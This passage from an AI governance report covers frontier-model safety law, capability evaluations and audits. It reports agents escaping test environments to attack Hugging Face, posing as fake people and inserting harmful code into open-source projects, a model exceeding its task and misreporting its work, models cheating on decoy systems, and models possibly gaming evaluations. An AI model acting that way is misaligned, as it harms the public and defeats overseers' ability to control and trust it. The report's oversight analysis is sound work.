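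Critics object that this protects too few people, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a worrying result by chance wouldn't qualify, and neither would a contractor hired to test the model. The engineer has some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who report lawbreaking. The gap therefore matters most when a danger is serious but the company hasn't broken any law.

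The RAISE Act has no comparable section. But New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and former employees, and it protects reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as of lawbreaking. In this respect, an outside tester may be better protected in New York than in California.

### Allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

Outsiders have already used OpenAI's published documents against it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, joined in all three of the allegations below.

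| Date in 2026 | Allegation | OpenAI's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with "high" hacking ability | The safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it couldn't | No announced penalty |
| July | The models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached the "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development | It didn't answer the question, but promised a technical report | No announced penalty |
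| September | OpenAI released three models without the risk ratings it had promised in May | It was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 | No announced penalty |

The February dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous". It had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model could work independently, so it relied on indirect tests and expert judgement. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

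The July allegation was just as hard to settle. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), the "critical" level requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models had probably met this standard, but acknowledged that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough. A company that writes its own thresholds can benefit if they are vague, whether or not it intended to.

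The September allegation is much easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in the framework to rate each new model from one to three on the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice names, including loss of control. Its safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings.

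OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had illustrated. If that is right, the missing ratings were a substantive omission. OpenAI had made a specific promise that anyone could check, and a watchdog had already accused it of breaking the same law, but OpenAI still did not publish the ratings.

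xAI has faced a similar complaint to OpenAI's. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated its August 2025 safety policy almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI couldn't be fined under it.

### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could release a model sooner by skipping an assessment that its framework requires. The new model would increase its revenue by 10%, and the developer would face a 50% chance of a $1 million fine. Each day gained would bring in

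0.1 × $20 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $5.5 million

The expected fine is $500,000, or about two hours of the extra revenue. Even if only a tenth of that revenue were profit, the developer would make more money by skipping any assessment that took a full day.

More violations would raise the total fine, but not by enough. If California treated four missing ratings for each of three models as 12 violations, the maximum would be $12 million. With the same 50% chance, the expected fine would equal about 26 hours of the extra revenue. The fine matters more to a smaller company. For one with $500 million in annual revenue, the law's threshold for a large developer, the expected fine for one violation would equal almost four days of its extra revenue.

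The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover, so the maximum fine grows with the company. A 50% chance of paying it has an expected cost equal to 55 days of the extra revenue, whatever the developer's size. A fine that large could plausibly change a release date, but California's fine almost certainly couldn't by itself.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Developers may have more to fear from older laws against deceiving the public. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that Axios story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), cites an unnamed source who says each demand is over 50 pages long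 and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

The FTC can use the internal records and the marketing to compare what a company knew with what it told its customers. On 26 October, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "engage constructively". The FTC hasn't announced any findings.

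State attorneys general have gone further. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, Fortune (2026) reports. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. On its first page, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept its experimental tests under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

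OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The case is only a few weeks old, and California has not yet proved its allegations.

OpenAI had described several of those missed signs in its own technical report in August. The report helped other developers and the public understand the attack, but it also gave the state material for a lawsuit. Other developers may decide to publish less after an incident. A law that required such reports would weaken this incentive, because a developer that stayed silent would also risk a penalty.

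## Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers try to get a model to do something dangerous under controlled conditions and measure how far it gets. This can uncover a danger that nobody at the company knows about yet, whereas fines and lawsuits can punish a company for hiding a danger it knows about.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested its GPT-6 Astra model for hacking ability and shows most of the steps in an evaluation.

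Testers start with a threat, which is a specific account of how the model could lead to serious harm. OpenAI considered whether criminals could use Astra to attack well-protected systems and whether Astra could attack them without anyone asking it to. Breaking the threat into parts helps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a software flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw. An attacker needs both, and a model can get much better at one without improving much at the other.

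Next, the testers choose tasks to stand in for the threat, since they can't have a model attack a real hospital. Many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Epoch AI describes several that cover hacking.

| Benchmark | Material | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 past software flaws | The model crashes the faulty program, but the same input doesn't crash the repaired version |
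| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | Up to 16 points per flaw for gaining more control, with full marks for running code of the model's choice |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs | The model uses the given flaw to run its own code and reads a secret string as proof |
| UK AI Security Institute cyber ranges | Two simulated computer networks | The number of steps the model completes in a long attack |

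Testers then try to elicit the model's full capabilities, usually by turning off the safeguards and giving it tools and plenty of computing time. OpenAI's published hacking scores for Astra come from a version with more cybersecurity access than ordinary customers get. For the institute's simulated networks, Epoch AI used results from runs of up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), except for one old model that had stopped making progress well before 10 million.

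Scoring involves choices too. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. If testers count single attempts, it scores 10%. OpenAI has scored some of its network exercises by whether any of 16 attempts succeeded, and on that rule the chance of a pass is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

if the attempts are independent. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one to an attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm.

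The testers then compare the results with a threshold, which the developer should have written down in advance. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven of those also committed to bringing out a model's full ability in tests. The other two, Magic and xAI, rely more heavily on benchmark scores than most. Relying on scores without that commitment is a weak safeguard, because a developer can stay under a numerical limit by testing with little effort.

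OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking has no numerical cutoff, so someone has to judge whether a result meets it, as the disputes over its wording showed. No benchmark could settle whether Astra could attack "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI also had experts test it against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, opening a web page was enough to let the attack run commands on the computer.

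The last step is deciding how to respond to the results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. It expanded the tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers initially.

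OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. Even so, the written threshold required protection during development as well as at release, and OpenAI had to say publicly whether Astra had reached it.

Thresholds can also go out of date. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

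### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Anthropic chose to give access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

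Outside tests supported the claim of a large improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant gain on simulated multi-step attacks. On Cooling Tower, the harder of the institute's two networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. But Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could seriously threaten well-defended systems.

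Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits, so the result is good evidence of a jump in that ability.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with an older tool. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms overall and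 better judgement about which flaws matter.

A written standard played only a small part in Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, listed hacking as an ability to investigate and mentioned limited access as a possible response, but set no threshold. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its policy had not required the restriction. The company restricted access because of the test results, which was probably wise, but no outsider could have held it to that decision in advance.

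### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. It based this decision on alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do. Developers often run these tests alongside capability evaluations, because a model that can hack is more dangerous if it ignores its instructions.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at telling users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it sometimes went further than the user had asked without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour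 (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, NPR, 2026). Persistence helps an agent repair a difficult program, but OpenAI had blamed the same trait for some of its incidents.

By then, OpenAI had a written procedure for such cases. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. But the version of the Preparedness Framework that METR compared covers biological and chemical threats, hacking and AI self-improvement, and does not include deception or going beyond the assigned task as categories. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or managers weighed the results and chose to be careful.

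Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is a fair criticism of the American laws in particular, because under SB 53 a less careful developer could have seen the same results and released the model, as long as it followed its own framework and didn't mislead the public.

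These cases show that tests can change what a company does before releasing a model, but not how often tests miss a dangerous capability, because a miss becomes known only if somebody later discovers the capability.

### What systematic testing would have caught in medical software

Medical device recalls give a rough estimate of how many faults testing can catch. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (Wallace and Kuhn, 2001) studied 342 software failures that led to recalls between 1983 and 1997. The records for 109 of them were detailed enough to show which conditions triggered the failure. About two thirds of those 109 needed only one condition, such as a particular setting, and only three needed more than two at once.

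Testing every pair of settings could therefore have triggered about 97% of these failures. For a device with ten on-off settings, six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of values for every two settings, whereas testing every possible combination of the ten would take 2^10 = 1,024 tests.

Wallace and Kuhn worked from recall records and didn't run tests. Their estimate holds only if a tester would have recognised the wrong result, and it leaves out faults that never led to a recall. We also don't know whether the 233 failures without enough detail had equally simple causes. The study still supports testing the product itself, because anyone who tried the right combination could easily have triggered many of the faults.

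Testing every pair of inputs is much harder for a language model than for a drug pump. The pump has a known list of settings, while a user can type anything into a chatbot, and an agent may take thousands of steps before it does something dangerous. Testers can't cover every pair, so they have to choose what to test.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass an official test and still fail in use. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised this pattern from signals such as steering wheel position and the length of the drive. It ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road.

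In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed laboratory tests in California.

The researchers published their results in 2014, and regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen and repeating the tests. In September 2015 the company admitted to using the software, which it had installed in about 11 million cars worldwide. US law required Volkswagen to describe such software in its application to sell the cars, but the company left it out, so an official who read the application carefully would have found nothing wrong.

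In the Volkswagen case, testing the cars worked better than reading the documentation, but only when the test resembled normal driving. The road test also had the advantages that its designers didn't work for Volkswagen and that the software didn't detect it.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Even an honest test with no failures leaves some doubt. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

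(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

A 1% failure rate could be serious. A service with 10 million sessions a day would have 100,000 failures a day, and an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

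OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems, along with decoy systems that they could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Even ten tests would be good evidence that Astra behaves differently under these conditions, because a model that cheated 56% of the time would have only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of not cheating in any of them. But ten clean tests would not come close to proving that Astra is safe, because they would still be consistent with a cheating rate of about 26%.

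The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the model. If they aren't, it applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 20% of real use resembles the test and the other 80% doesn't. After 300 clean trials, the highest overall failure rate that the evidence allows is

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.802

or about 80%. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but the test alone can't rule it out. Volkswagen's engineers could have run 300 laboratory tests, or 300,000, without learning anything about emissions on the road.

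The trials may also not be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 rewordings of each of ten problems, the model may respond to all the versions of a problem in the same way. The evidence would then be closer to that from ten trials than from 300, and the bound would again be about 26%.

### Why a low score can mislead

A success in a capability evaluation is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into a realistic, well-protected system even once has shown that it can. If it fails in all 300 attempts, the rule of three puts its success rate with the same tools and instructions below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but it might succeed on the first attempt with a better method. How convincing a low score is therefore depends on how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

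A model may also behave differently in a test. Test problems often look artificial, and a model may have learned in training to recognise likely tests. It might then follow the rules more carefully than usual or, more worryingly, hide an ability on purpose. This behaviour can arise without anyone programming it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers programmed it into their cars. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on whether the model games its evaluations or only pretends to share its developer's aims during them. It also covers tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems.

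Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests look more like ordinary work. For example, OpenAI used simulations based on its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, to forecast how Astra would misbehave. But these simulations cover only the kinds of work that OpenAI's staff do, and a criminal would use the model differently.

### When the tests become too easy

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between stronger and weaker models when both get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. This shows that it is very good at turning known flaws into exploits, but a much more capable model would get the same score. Many of the flaws were public before OpenAI trained Astra, so it may have seen the answers.

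OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set too, so memorisation probably does not explain its whole advantage. But 20 problems are too few for a precise comparison, and the new set, like the old one, will become vulnerable to memorisation by later models.

Saturated benchmarks caused confusion about Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Some commentators argued that it was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that scores on several of the benchmarks they used were almost at the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. Some evaluators had also tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

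The highest achievable score on an evaluation isn't always 100%. The ExploitGym paper estimated that only 60% to 70% of its problems could be solved under the standard rules. If the true figure were 65%, a model that solved 500 of the 898 problems would score 56% but would have solved about 86% of the solvable ones. This estimate is doubtful, because OpenAI's count of unsolved problems implies that its models together solved 700, or 78%. Either more problems are solvable than the paper estimated, or some of the solutions broke the rules.

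METR reported in November 2026 that models' ability to do AI research was improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. It had to introduce new, harder tasks, and public models could already complete some that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Tasks of that length are expensive to write and check, so evaluators may struggle to replace them as quickly as models master them.

### When the test is the hazard

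Other tests besides the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face have caused trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also seen models leave their test environments. The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts by agents to pose online as people who don't exist and to slip harmful code into software that volunteers maintain in public. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol was behind two.

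Good elicitation makes this problem worse. The tester removes the safeguards, supplies hacking tools and lets the model keep trying for a long time, all of which would help it escape. Stronger isolation and monitoring are better than giving the model less time or fewer tools, which would make the test understate its ability, but both take time and money. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve both, and held back some larger training runs for longer.

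A successful evaluation can also create dangerous information. During the test on recent V8 flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had to tell the software's maintainers, and until they fixed the flaws, the test records contained working instructions for an attack. A developer has to protect such records about as carefully as the model itself.

Evaluators cannot responsibly run a full test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons, so they use written questions, harmless laboratory tasks or separate parts of the process, and then estimate what the model could do with a real pathogen. These tests avoid the hazard, but they resemble the real threat less closely than hacking tests, which can use a simulated network much like a real one.

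### What a record adds to a test

A reader who learns only that a model "scored 40% on hacking" doesn't know how many attempts it had, whether its safeguards were on, or which version the testers used.

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a standard form for recording these details. The researchers, who work at Meta, point out that datasets and models already have such forms, while evaluations mostly don't. Theirs has 27 questions, some compulsory and some optional, in five groups:

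- who made the evaluation, when and for what purpose
- what ability or property it measures
- what material it uses, and where that material came from
- how the testers run and score it
- how reliable and valid it is, including whether the model could have seen the answers in training

If evaluators had attached the form and the exact model version to each result, they would have prevented some of the confusion described above. The form's question about answers in training, for instance, covers the problem that led OpenAI to replace ExploitBench. Bordes and colleagues tried the form on well-known tests of image recognition, programming and conversation, none of which evaluates dangerous capabilities. STREAM is a better fit for dangerous capability evaluations because its questions about elicitation and expert comparisons are more specific.

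A good record lets the developer or someone else repeat the test, which is especially valuable after an update. The FDA examined 242 recalls of medical devices for software failures between 1992 and 1998 and traced 192 of them (79%) to changes manufacturers made after the product first went on sale. An AI developer that has kept its tasks, settings and scoring rules can run the same evaluation on each new version and see whether an ability has appeared.

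Records also make comparison possible, but missing details limit it. Epoch AI's index left out Mythos Preview's three complete attacks on Cooling Tower, perhaps the most striking result of all, because the AI Security Institute hadn't published the model's average score on that network. The index included results from XBOW, a security company, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm how XBOW had run the test.

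Documentation lets critics raise objections to a result that they could not raise from the scores alone. Epoch AI examined CyberGym and found that about 5% of its problems were described too vaguely to solve reliably, so it treated 95% as the maximum score. It also suspected that some models had caused crashes through flaws other than the intended ones.

Developers should limit what they publish. Published problems and answers may end up in the next model's training data, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping evaluation materials secure so that developers can't tune their models to them (Song, Xue et al., 2025). A developer can publish the method and scores and keep the problems private, but readers then have to trust its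 description of the problems unless someone outside the company can examine them.

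## Audits of documents, of practices and of models

An auditor can read a developer's documents, check whether its staff do what the documents describe, or test the model directly. People call all three "audits", so you can't conclude much from a company passing one unless you know what the auditors examined.

### What each kind of audit can find

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a hacking test before every release, and its report on the latest model gives a score below the danger threshold. An auditor of documents needs only the framework, the report and perhaps the technical file. With these, the auditor can notice a missing test or a score that the developer compared with the wrong threshold, but not a score that somebody made up.

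An auditor of practices also needs the raw test logs, the minutes of the release meeting and permission to question staff. The logs might show that the testers used an older version of the model, and an interview might reveal that a manager overruled them. But if the staff ran a weak test in good faith because the framework required nothing stronger, their practice matches the document and the developer passes the audit.

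An auditor of the model needs access to it, preferably in a version without safeguards, and enough computing time to test it properly. Of the three kinds of auditor, only this one is likely to discover an ability that nobody at the company knows about. Producing new evidence is the first step of the detection chain, and model testing does this, whereas auditors of documents and practices mostly check existing evidence. But the auditor can't learn from testing a model whether the company protects it from theft or is using a more dangerous one internally.

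### The silicone in the PIP implants

Auditors of practices can miss a fraud if the company knows when they are coming. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had appointed the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, which audited PIP's procedures for making and checking the implants. *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by Poly Implant Prosthese (PIP)* (2010), a press release from the French regulator Afssaps, states that most of the implants made since 2001 contained a different gel from the one in the approved file.

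PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the gel from inspectors, according to Richards in *Breast Implants Arrest Made*. *The PIP Breast Implant Scandal* (2013), a blog about the case, says that TÜV Rheinland announced its visits ten days ahead, so employees seem to have had plenty of time to hide it. Clinica's *TÜV "thoroughly deceived" by PIP over breast implant CE mark* reports that TÜV Rheinland later said PIP had "thoroughly deceived" its product testers.

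The fraud was discovered because implants were bursting inside patients. Afssaps noticed a rise in reported ruptures in late 2009. Its *PIP Silicone Gel Pre-filled Implants* (2011) mentions several unsuccessful exchanges with the company. Inspectors from Afssaps went to the factory from 16 to 18 March 2010. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that they were acting on a tip and found six discarded containers of Silopren, an industrial silicone. The gel in the implants did not match PIP's manufacturing files, according to the Ministry of Labour, Employment and Health's *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2011). Afssaps suspended sales on 29 March, about nine years after the substitution began.

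Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using approved silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

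That left a gap, because an auditor who makes only announced visits is unlikely to find such evidence. The court left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while the German courts that had ruled by then had not. MedBound Times' *The PIP Breast Implant Scandal* reports that a Paris appeals court found the company partially liable in May 2021.

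Europe's newer Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. An AI auditor could similarly check that customers are using the model that the developer tested. Schmitt's point about invoices also applies to AI. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so an auditor who compares the developer's computing records with its list of models might discover an undisclosed one.

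### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

PIP had appointed its own auditor. Most auditing works this way, although it gives auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when firms no longer choose their auditors.

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and wastewater pollution, and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably inventing readings without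 measuring anything.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

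Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The old system had therefore been rewarding dishonesty, and replacing a few bad firms would not have fixed the problem.

The factories also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower than at factories under the old system. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts, and they had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

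This is unusually good evidence that independence matters, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the factories received them all together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. For example, if auditors had received higher pay without random re-checks, a factory could still have bribed them.

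Pollution audits are easier to check than AI audits. A second team could return about ten days later and measure the same chimney. A second team can also repeat a hacking test if the developer has kept the same version of the model, but it may get a higher score by using better methods, even if the original auditors were honest.

### New York City's hiring audits

Honest auditors are little help if companies can decide they don't need an audit. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool.

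In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so two companies could use identical software and reach different answers.

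The study calls this situation "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The city's fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but an audit that shows bias could help applicants win much more in a discrimination case.

The published audits have problems of their own. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 that they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The auditors had to compare how often a tool selected people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is

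0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, though the city's law doesn't require a tool to reach that figure. Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose another 50 women had not stated their sex and the tool advanced only five of them. The true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. An auditor would have missed this even after calculating correctly from the available data.

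In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Some of these may turn out not to be violations, but the gap is large, and the Comptroller blamed the agency for not using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office. The agency had read the public audits, but without enough technical help.

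The agency mostly waited for complaints, and few arrived. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of them never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

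Null compliance should be less of a problem for frontier AI laws. Only a handful of companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a regulator can list them and ask why a report is missing. The reports will probably be harder to understand than those in New York, because a capability evaluation is much more complicated than a ratio of two percentages.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer should give. The higher levels combine all three kinds of audit and rely less on the company's word.

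| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; ability to query several versions of a model; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
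| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the model; test logs; interviews across the company | Careless testing; selective reporting of results; staff not following policy | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any part of the company | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
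| 4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections; checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, even with small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced. They thought in January 2026 that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. At levels 1 and 2, the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An audit that is practical today could therefore catch a careless developer, but it might well miss one that behaved like PIP.

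The researchers also warn that an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company. For instance, auditors might carefully test a developer's public chatbot while the developer's staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have made this mistake, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model.

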